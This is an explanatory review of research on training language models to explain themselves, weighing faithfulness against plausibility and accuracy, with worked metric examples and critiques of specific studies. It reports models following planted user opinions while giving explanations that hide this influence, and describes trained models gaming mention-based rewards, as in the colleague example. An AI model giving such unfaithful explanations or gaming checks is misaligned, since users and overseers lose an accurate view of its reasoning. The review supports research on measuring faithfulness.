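# Tradeoffs among faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy when language models are trained to explain themselves

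## What the three goals mean and how they are measured

Large language models can give reasons for their answers, which researchers call self-explanations. Users read them when deciding whether to believe an answer, and safety researchers read them for signs that a model relied on something it should have ignored. Developers can train models to explain themselves better, with three goals in mind. A self-explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Accuracy is whether the answer itself is right. Training for one of these goals can help, harm or have no effect on the others.

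An explanation can easily meet one of these goals and miss the others. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic model, multiple-choice questions to which the user had added an opinion about the answer. One question was whether it is plausible that Kenta Maeda, a baseball pitcher, threw to first base in the American League Championship Series. Without the opinion, Claude answered correctly that it is. When the user suggested the other option, Claude chose it and argued that Maeda played for a National League team, while the question was about the American League. The explanation did not mention the user's suggestion.

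That explanation is plausible, at least to someone who does not follow baseball closely, but it is unfaithful because the suggestion changed the answer. A model can also give an accurate answer with an unfaithful explanation. The researchers drew the suggested letters at random, so some were correct, and a model could follow one of those without mentioning it.

Researchers call a planted hint of this sort a cue. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported answers in line with a planted bias, and only one mentioned the bias. Later tests have found more acknowledgement, though the figures vary. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a user's opinion had changed the answer,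 those models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and their neighbours

Most of this literature takes its definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting because it has legal consequences.

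They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not need the explanation. Raters can judge only whether the text makes sense, which is plausibility. Answers that people have marked as correct are no better as a standard, because they reflect human ideas of what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

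Evidence that explanations help people also does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights would still carry no information about which words the model used.

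The same authors doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and most of the measurements below are graded in this way.

Plausibility has a less settled meaning. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, count factual correctness as well as logical coherence. The second definition overlaps with accuracy, because an explanation of a wrong answer will often contain a false statement, and raters who notice it will give the explanation a lower rating. If plausibility ratings rise after training, the rise may therefore be partly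 due to more accurate answers.

Two further qualities sit close to plausibility. Readability is how easily a person can follow the text, whether or not it convinces them. Legibility is how easily a weaker reader can check whether the reasoning and the answer are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set legibility apart from explaining the model at all, since a reader can verify a solution while ignoring how the model arrived at it. A clean worked solution to an arithmetic problem is legible even if the model guessed the answer first. (Anthropic uses "legibility" more loosely, for whether a reader can understand the text.)

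Accuracy is the share of task questions that the model answers correctly, regardless of how it explains its answers. Young's study shows how separate accuracy is from faithfulness. About 6.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, have wrong official answers. Those errors distort accuracy scores but do not affect whether a model acknowledged a cue.

### Text written before the answer and after it

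A language model produces text in order, with each piece depending on what came before. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot change that answer. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before answering, so it can change the answer directly. People use it because working through a problem in steps raises scores on many tasks. Since the reasoning can affect the answer, any reward for its wording, such as for brevity, candour or tidiness, may also change accuracy.

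The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both a model's answers and its post-hoc explanations, so training one can change the other. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes how developers who reward only a model's final outputs also reshape its reasoning text. Likewise, training a model to explain better can change its later answers, even though a post-hoc explanation comes too late to change the answer it explains. A study of post-hoc explanations therefore still has to report accuracy before and after training.

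What faithfulness can mean also depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning. A post-hoc explanation, written after the answer, can have only explanatory faithfulness. Researchers test for causal faithfulness by cutting a chain of thought short, or inserting a mistake into it, and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, found that models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. A chain of thought that the model ignores is in effect a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes before the answer.

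### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so most tests change the input and observe what happens to the answer. The changed input is called a counterfactual input.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that inserts words into a model's input. If an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. In one example, a model read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument and had to compare this with the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied the statement nor ruled it out. When "blue" was inserted before "suit" in the statement, the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person,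 without mentioning the color.

This test covers only insertions that changed the answer, and its designers say it is not a complete measure. A model can also pass every time by repeating its whole input in each explanation, which mentions every influential word but doesn't show the reader which words mattered.

Closing the loophole also requires looking at insertions that don't change the answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate this with a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" before "stayed" might change the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.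 An insertion may or may not change the answer, and the explanation may or may not mention it, which gives four cases.

Siegel and colleagues turn the four cases into a score called phi-CCT. Let *I* be 1 when the inserted factor changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be 1 when the explanation mentions the factor and 0 otherwise. Phi-CCT is the correlation between *I* and *M* over a whole dataset. Take 100 invented cases, balanced so that the factor changed the answer in half of them:

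| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation omits the factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Factor did not change the answer | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Call the four inner cells *a* = 40, *b* = 10, *c* = 5 and *d* = 45. For two yes-or-no variables the correlation reduces to

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{40 \times 45 - 10 \times 5}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 45 \times 55}} = \frac{1750}{2487} \approx 0.70$$

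A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that mentions carry no information about influence.

If the model instead mentions the factor 90% of the time, regardless of whether the factor influenced its answer, the cells become 45, 5, 45 and 5. The top of the fraction is then 45 × 5 − 5 × 45, which is zero, so the correlation is zero. If the model always or never mentions the factor, the bottom of the fraction is also zero and the correlation is undefined, but researchers score it as zero. Cheah and colleagues train on a simpler reward, which gives one point when the model mentions a factor that influenced its answer or leaves out one that didn't. The model in the table would collect 85 points out of 100. A model that always mentions the factor would collect 50, the same as it would average by tossing a coin.

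The same table yields two other common figures. Recall is the share of influential factors that the explanations mention, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of uninfluential factors that they leave out, 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine the two into a geometric mean, the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}} = \sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90} \approx 0.85$$

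In the experiments, recall and specificity measure how well a second model, which reads the chain of thought, predicts whether a cue swayed the answer. Always mentioning the factor gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the G-mean is 0. The G-mean and phi-CCT are not interchangeable, because mentioning the factor at random half the time gives a G-mean of 0.5 but a phi-CCT of 0.

The G-mean and phi also behave differently when few factors are influential, which matters because most random insertions change nothing. If recall stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 but only one factor in 101 is influential, the G-mean stays at 0.85 while phi drops to about 0.22. Phi drops because explanations now mention far more factors that had no influence than factors that did. This is also why Siegel and colleagues found that phi-CCT favours concise explanations. A phi-CCT score means little unless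 the share of influential cases is also known.

Even the yes-or-no judgement of whether an explanation acknowledges a cue can vary with the method used to make it. Young reports that three automated ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Another family of tests checks whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Chen and colleagues test whether it lets someone predict the model's answers to other inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it sounded sensible. Among the follow-up questions that the explanation bears on, precision is the share for which the reader's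 prediction matches the model's answer. Generality is how varied the follow-up questions are.

Simulatability is narrower than faithfulness because it requires that a human can use the explanation. A printout of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would not help anyone predict the model's behaviour. Human predictions are expensive to collect, so many experiments, including those of Hase and Potts, have a language model read the explanations and make the predictions instead.

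A third approach suits explanations that highlight words in the input. Some come from feature attribution methods, which give each word a score for its estimated contribution to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such highlights, delete words and record how the model's confidence in its original answer changes:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{input without the highlighted words})$$

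$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{highlighted words alone})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a model answers "Forest" with probability 0.90. If deleting the highlighted words lowers this to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and the words evidently mattered. If the highlighted words alone give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and the words were nearly enough to produce the original probability. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Neither formula applies directly to explanations in ordinary prose, because these use words that never appeared in the input.

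All of these tests rely on inferring a model's reasons from its behaviour. Some researchers doubt that this measures faithfulness, including Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*.

### Measuring plausibility, legibility and accuracy

Plausibility is simpler to measure because people are the right judges of it. Researchers ask raters to score explanations or choose between two of them, or they compare the model's reasons with a human rationale, which is the words or reasons a person gave for a label. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted span as matching a human one when the two share more than half of all the words they cover together. They state that this agreement does not show that the model relied on those words.

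Their own results include a case where the two kinds of measure disagree. On movie reviews, they scored words for the same model in several ways. These included attention weights, which are internal numbers governing how much each word feeds into later computation, and LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but the words LIME picked mattered more to the model (0.187 against 0.129 on comprehensiveness).

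To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave people limited time to judge whether a solution was correct and recorded how often their judgments were right. Accuracy is a benchmark score. The model answers a fixed set of questions, and a program compares its answers with the official ones.

### Training methods and what counts as a tradeoff

The simplest way to train explanations is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The rule can be automatic. Cheah and colleagues, for instance, reward agreement between what an explanation mentions and what influenced the model, while Kirchner and colleagues use the score from a smaller model that checks solutions.

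Human approval is harder to express as a rule. People rank responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Šekrst calls this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant technique for tuning chat models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses pairs of responses to adjust the language model's weights so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

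In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and a scorer keeps the best, with no change to the model's weights. Hase and Potts give typical figures for one of their settings. Their simulator predicted the model's answer correctly from about 75% of single chains of thought, and for 85% of questions it did so from at least one of eight chains. Developers can also train on the selected responses, as Hase and Potts do.

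Researchers often compare models on two goals by plotting one goal on each axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on the other. A model well short of the frontier can improve on both. If a study finds that training raises faithfulness and accuracy together, it may have started from such a model, and the two goals may still conflict in models closer to the frontier.

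A tradeoff is a loss on one goal caused by training for another. To show one, researchers need to measure both goals on the same model with and without that training. Ideally, the comparison model has had an equal amount of training on some other reward, since almost any further training can change accuracy slightly.

A low correlation between two goals is much weaker evidence of a tradeoff. Chen and colleagues found that the precision of explanations did not correlate with their plausibility. A reader therefore cannot judge precision by how convincing an explanation is, and training for approval may well fail to improve precision, but this finding does not show that such training would make precision worse. Agarwal and colleagues go further and suggest that the push for plausible explanations may reduce faithfulness. This causal claim needs an intervention to support it.

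*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that explained an answer by editing the input until the answer would change. When the prompt told them to pick out evidence-like words first, their edits scored higher on similarity to human edits and lower on faithfulness. The instruction caused this loss without any change to the models' weights. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained models to solve grade-school math problems. Training only for correct answers produced their most accurate model, but its solutions were hard for people to check. Rewarding checkability as well kept the solutions legible but sacrificed some accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax.

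## Training explanations to name what drove the answer

The most direct way to make explanations more faithful is to measure faithfulness and train the model to improve the score. Three recent studies did this with small open-weight models, and all three raised that score, at least in most settings. They offer little or no evidence about plausibility. In two of them, some accuracy figures look worse than the papers' own summaries suggest.

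### Rewarding explanations that mention the right things

Cheah and colleagues ask a model a question, then insert a random word or an opinion into the question and ask again. The word is usually an adverb or adjective. The opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", always favors a wrong option. The model then sees the changed question and its new answer, and writes an explanation. A program searches the explanation for the inserted word or for the person whose opinion was inserted. The explanation gets a point if what it mentions matches what influenced the answer.

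Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and the update makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Half of the insertions in the data are influential, so a model gains nothing by always leaving them out of its explanations. The training questions come from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and Social-IQA, which covers everyday social situations. The researchers held out two other datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA, to test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar questions.

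They report results as phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Model and type of insertion tested | Untrained | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| Llama3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
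| *Unfamiliar datasets* | | | |
| Llama3.1-8B, random words | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| Llama3.1-8B, opinions | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

On familiar datasets, training clearly worked for the type of insertion the model was trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, the only large gain was Qwen's on inserted opinions. Llama reached a modest 0.246 on these, and both models stayed close to zero on random words.

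Transfer between the two types of insertion was weak. In Cheah and colleagues' table, Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. It scored 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, which is within the margin of error of its starting point. Llama may show some transfer from opinions to random words, but Qwen shows none. In their text, Cheah and colleagues instead report the 0.178 as Llama's score on opinions after training only on random words, and they read it as a hint that the model had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure.

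The models may score highly on opinions by following a simple rule, such as "mention the opinion if the answer agrees with it". This is possible because an opinion names an option and the model sees its own answer before it explains. The rule would probably earn much of the reward, but an outsider could apply it without knowing how the model decided. Random words don't name an option, so the rule wouldn't work for them. One printed example counts against this reading, though. Both models trained on opinions chose the option that "my family" favoured, would have chosen it without the opinion, and correctly left the family out of the explanation.

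An explanation can earn full reward for mentioning a colleague's answer without saying that it changed the model's own. In one example, the question is whether a bicyclist riding along in a helmet and black jacket is fixing his bike. Qwen answers no, but switches to "maybe" (option C) when the user says a colleague chose that answer. The untrained model explains the switch without mentioning the colleague. The trained model's explanation is much the same, but ends with "The colleague's answer of C is correct," which earns full reward. A reader learns that the model noticed the colleague's answer, but could easily think the model had reached the same view independently.

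The program can also miss mentions of the inserted factor. When the inserted word was "educated", a trained Qwen model explained that the original sentence gave no information about people's "education level". This arguably mentions the factor, but the program gave no reward because it searched for forms of the word itself.

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a simpler task, in which the model answers yes or no to whether an insertion changed its answer. They conclude that this taught models to detect influence but not to disclose it. The paper's text gives 0.664 and 0.607 as the detection scores for opinions, but these are the reinforcement learning scores from the table above. In the separate table for detection, Qwen scores 0.552 on random words and 0.592 on opinions, up from 0.239 and −0.049. On unfamiliar datasets it reached only 0.115 and 0.132. Llama's rows in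 that table are hard to trust because they show each version doing far better on the type of insertion it did not train on, so two labels were probably swapped.

Detection improved, at least for Qwen on familiar data. The evidence that disclosure did not also improve is mostly descriptive. The researchers report that these models gave generic explanations, often stating that the word had not affected the decision. They also say they could not rule out that training on one-word answers simply teaches a model to stop writing early.

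Reinforcement learning made explanations shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Shorter text has fewer chances to mention something by accident. The researchers checked for copying too and found no significant rise in the share of words taken from the prompt. They warn that the shorter explanations may leave out context that human overseers need, but this is an inference, since they collected no ratings of plausibility or readability. They also did not compare task performance before and after training, so the study cannot show whether accuracy fell as faithfulness improved.

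The missing accuracy figures also make the faithfulness gain harder to interpret. Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential only once, using the model before training. Training then changed the weights that produce both the answers and the explanations, so an opinion that used to sway the model might no longer do so. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from answers shifting toward the old labels. They also describe the final evaluation inconsistently, saying in one place that it uses the trained model's answers and in another that it uses the original model's.

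Agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour can increase because either one changes. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose which to change, training either the model's stated rules to predict its behaviour or its behaviour to follow those rules. A version of Cheah and colleagues' method that recomputed influence at every step would help distinguish these two kinds of change.

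### Matching the words behind the answer

Searching for a mention only works for factors that somebody has inserted. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, look at the whole question instead. They use feature attribution to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the model's answer, and then how much each word contributed to the explanation that the model wrote afterwards. The explanation counts as consistent if both sets of scores put the words in a similar order. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation:

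$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose a question has five words, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the explanation. Four words differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.80. Real scores are much lower. In one example, a model chose the answer "windy", and the words "sails" and "windy" contributed most to that choice. The highest-scoring of its five explanations (0.25) was that wind fills sails, and the lowest-scoring (0.08) focused on calm seas.

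For training, the model writes five explanations of each answer. The researchers pair the most consistent explanation with the least consistent one and train the model on these pairs with DPO. They then compare three arrangements: the untrained model answers and explains, the untrained model answers and the tuned model explains, or the tuned model does both. The table shows the average correlation on ECQA (commonsense questions) and ARC-Easy (school science questions), with LIME as the attribution method.

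| Model and dataset | Untrained model does both | Tuned model only explains | Tuned model does both | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 | 81.6% | 81.0% |

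These gains are consistent but small. Admoni and colleagues mostly report them as percentages, which makes them look larger because the starting values are so low. On ARC-Easy, they say the 8B model's worst-of-five score nearly doubled, but it went from −0.019 to 0.018, and a percentage change from a negative number has no clear meaning. On ECQA, the best of five explanations from the untrained 8B model averaged 0.313, far above the tuned model's average of 0.206. Some of that advantage is due to chance, because the same score was used to choose the best explanation and to evaluate it. Even so, training captured only a little of the variation already present in the untrained model's explanations.

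The accuracy losses in the table are about a point or less, or roughly three to eleven questions on each test. Training with another attribution method, layer integrated gradients (LIG), raised accuracy slightly in three cases out of four. These results show no sign of a serious loss of accuracy on datasets the model had trained on. On datasets it had not trained on, the 8B model lost accuracy in all four comparisons, with the biggest fall from 81.3% to 77.7% on CODAH, another commonsense test. Chance could account for much of that fall, which is ten questions out of 278, but the results only weakly support the claim that the method does not degrade accuracy. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by less than a point.

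If the tuned model only writes the explanations and the untrained model still gives every answer, accuracy cannot fall. However, the gain in consistency is smaller and less reliable. It nearly vanishes for the 3B model on ECQA, and on CODAH the 8B explainer did slightly worse than the untrained model. The explainer is also a different model from the one that gave the answer, so its text is closer to an outside observer's report than to a self-explanation.

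How much these results reveal about faithfulness depends on the attribution scores. Models trained with LIG scores improved little or not at all when tested with LIME, and Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different notions of importance. They also compared how LIME and LIG rank the same five explanations across 10,880 questions, and describe the agreement as moderate. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. But two random rankings of five items would agree on the best one 20% of the time and share, on average, 60% of their top three. If the reported overlap is also an average, LIME and LIG agree no more than chance about which explanations are faithful.

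Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not merely exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, which they did not train on, improved too. This is weak evidence, since they compute cosine similarity from the same attribution scores, and a quirk of LIME could raise both measures. The gains also may not extend far beyond Llama. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, the worst-of-five score rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. The researchers say the trends hold, but these results are close to no effect.

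In one of the study's comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on the most consistent explanations, without any rejected ones, raised accuracy on ECQA from 70.3% to 71.5% but lowered average consistency from 0.182 to 0.107. One possible reason is that most of the words in a free-text explanation have little to do with what makes it consistent, so a model can copy the style without the consistency. Pairing good and bad explanations of the same answer makes consistency stand out more.

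Admoni and colleagues also ran a small study of plausibility, which Cheah and colleagues did not. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations, 40 from models before training and 40 from after, on a scale from 1 (implausible) to 3 (highly plausible). The average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. Four or five ratings one point lower would be enough to produce that difference.

Untrained explanations also scored within 0.08 of the scale's maximum, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement, and it would miss any difference between a good explanation and a very good one. The raters never compared two explanations side by side and were instructed to ignore outside knowledge and alternative answers. The study would still have detected a drastic loss of quality, and the researchers present it only as a sanity check for that. It does not establish that the training leaves plausibility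 unchanged.

### Learning from constructed explanations

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) wrote their own training examples. They covered up each word of an input in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell, which is in effect the comprehensiveness score of a single word. The word that caused the largest fall became the basis of an explanation in one of three styles. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the attribution explanation is the word "hate", the redaction explanation is the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual explanation is a sentence that should get the opposite label, such as "I love waking up early." They fine-tuned two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples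 for each style and task, mixed with 10,000 of the models' original training examples to limit forgetting. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting news by topic.

An explanation is scored by making the edit it implies and checking whether the model's answer changes. After training, scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On sentiment, for example, the 13B model's score rose from 0.140 to 0.255 in the attribution style and from 0.303 to 0.595 in the counterfactual style. Training the models on correct answers instead brought little improvement and sometimes a decline, so extra practice at the task does not fully explain the gains.

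No model could score near 1 on this test, because often no single word is enough to change an answer. The constructed attributions name the most influential word by design, yet they changed the answer in only 34% of cases for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model. The trained models came fairly close to that limit, scoring 0.300 and 0.255. Many of the explanations that fail the test may therefore have named the right word.

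Doi and colleagues found more transfer than Cheah and colleagues. Models trained to list the important word (the attribution style) also got better at blanking it out or replacing it, which they had not practised. This makes sense because all three styles require knowing which word mattered, whereas detecting an odd adverb and reporting a user's influence may be separate skills. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only in the attribution style, where it was small. Training on sentiment added 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on news. When the models could list several words, the gains held up in the attribution style but not consistently in the other two.

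Accuracy is where this study gives most cause for concern. Doi and colleagues write that they saw no significant drop. Their appendix gives these figures:

| Model and training | Sentiment | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 73.7% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 7B, attribution | 80.4% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| 7B, redaction | 78.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 70.0% | 74.0% | 63.4% |
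| 13B, untrained | 71.2% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| 13B, attribution | 78.8% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| 13B, redaction | 77.3% | 70.3% | 80.7% |
| 13B, counterfactual | 79.5% | 69.8% | 81.8% |

On SNLI, accuracy fell in all six cases, by as much as 16 points. On news, both models lost almost 22 points with the attribution style. Each test had about 5,000 questions, so these losses are far too large to be due to chance. Sentiment accuracy mostly rose, which may be why the researchers found the overall results acceptable. Their main concern was whether the models could still do the tasks well enough to evaluate.

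Any narrow training on tens of thousands of one-word or one-sentence outputs might have done similar damage, so the damage may not be due to faithfulness itself. Training a model on the same number of explanations built around randomly chosen words could test this. The same comparison would also test whether the faithfulness gains came from the model becoming less sure of its answers. A less certain model changes its answers more easily when any word is removed, which would raise its faithfulness score even if its explanations were no better.

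The researchers left it to future work to study whether people find the explanations plausible and useful. A one-word explanation is easy to read, but a reader learns very little from it about why the word mattered.

### Length as a tradeoff in its own right

All three methods reward explanations for naming the right factors, and the number of factors an explanation names depends heavily on its length. A short explanation will leave out some factors that influenced the answer, while a long one will include some that didn't. Siegel and colleagues studied this tradeoff in 75 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into questions, much as Cheah and colleagues did. They asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations that were "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or gave no instruction about length.

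They treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts insertions into influential and uninfluential. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninfluential insertions that it mentions. Longer explanations raise both. Which length looks more faithful then depends on how common influential insertions are. If *k* is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones, then

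$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR})}}$$

Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 50% of influential insertions and 10% of the others, while its comprehensive ones mention 80% and 30%. If half of all insertions are influential, the comprehensive explanations score higher, at 0.50 against 0.44. But for Qwen 2.5 72B on the ComVE dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer. At that rate, the concise explanations would score higher, at 0.15 against 0.13, even though the model and its explanations are the same in both cases.

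The share of inserted words that are influential matters for training as well as for measurement. Cheah and colleagues trained and tested on data in which half of the inserted words were influential. If both kinds of error were equally common, their Llama model's score of 0.536 on random words would mean that it mentioned about 77% of influential words and 23% of the rest. At those rates, if 1.4% of words were influential, only about one in 22 of the words it mentioned would have changed the answer. Training on a more realistic mixture would create the opposite problem, because a model could get nearly all of the reward by never mentioning an inserted word.

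Siegel and colleagues propose the F-AUROC metric to get around this. They plot each length setting's true positive rate against its false positive rate. They add the points (0, 0), for explanations that never mention anything, and (1, 1), for explanations that mention everything, then draw the outer boundary and measure the area beneath it. In the example above, the boundary runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8) to (1, 1), and the area is about 0.79. A model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The calculation does not use the share of influential insertions. The score also reflects a model's ability to give either a short or a full explanation on request, rather than its default length.

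Some apparent differences between training methods came from explanation length. Pretrained models, which had only human-written explanations to imitate, looked more faithful than instruction-tuned models on e-SNLI and less faithful on ECQA. The human explanations are short in e-SNLI and long in ECQA, and the pretrained models copied their length. For a given model size, instruction tuning mostly moved explanations along the same tradeoff curve between mentions and false mentions, without clearly improving it. Any study that reports a higher phi-CCT after training should therefore check whether explanation length also changed, as Cheah and colleagues did.

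Within each family, larger models scored as more faithful, and in the Qwen 2.5 family they could mention more of the influential words at the same rate of false mentions. Faithfulness also correlated with task accuracy on every metric, most strongly on F-AUROC. This comparison between models suggests that faithfulness and accuracy do not generally conflict on tasks like these, but it does not show how training one model to be faithful would affect its accuracy.

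Longer reasoning does not reliably improve explanations. The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar test of newer ones, which varied how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reasoned. With more reasoning, Claude's explanations became slightly better at helping another model predict Claude's answers, but GPT-5.2's explanations did not improve. Across proprietary models, longer reasoning was associated with slightly less helpful explanations, though harder questions could cause both.

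Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to counting every omission as unfaithful. They argue that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so a missing cue may only show that the account is incomplete. They had small models write many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answer, extra attempts made little difference.

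The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its explanations would reach it in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees one. The objection is stronger against mention-based rewards. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to name cues rather than to reflect what drove their decisions, and the sentence about the colleague's correct answer shows what that could look like.

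Siegel and colleagues share some of this worry about their own metrics. They call a metric gameable to the extent that a model can score well on it when its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced it. A metric that checks only whether influential words appear is completely gameable, because a model that repeats the whole question gets a perfect score. They prove that a model whose mentions are independent in this way can score no higher than chance on phi-CCT (0) and F-AUROC (0.5). The proof covers only this crudest form of gaming. A model trained on these metrics could still learn to discuss only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts no other words, or to list words with no reasoning between them.

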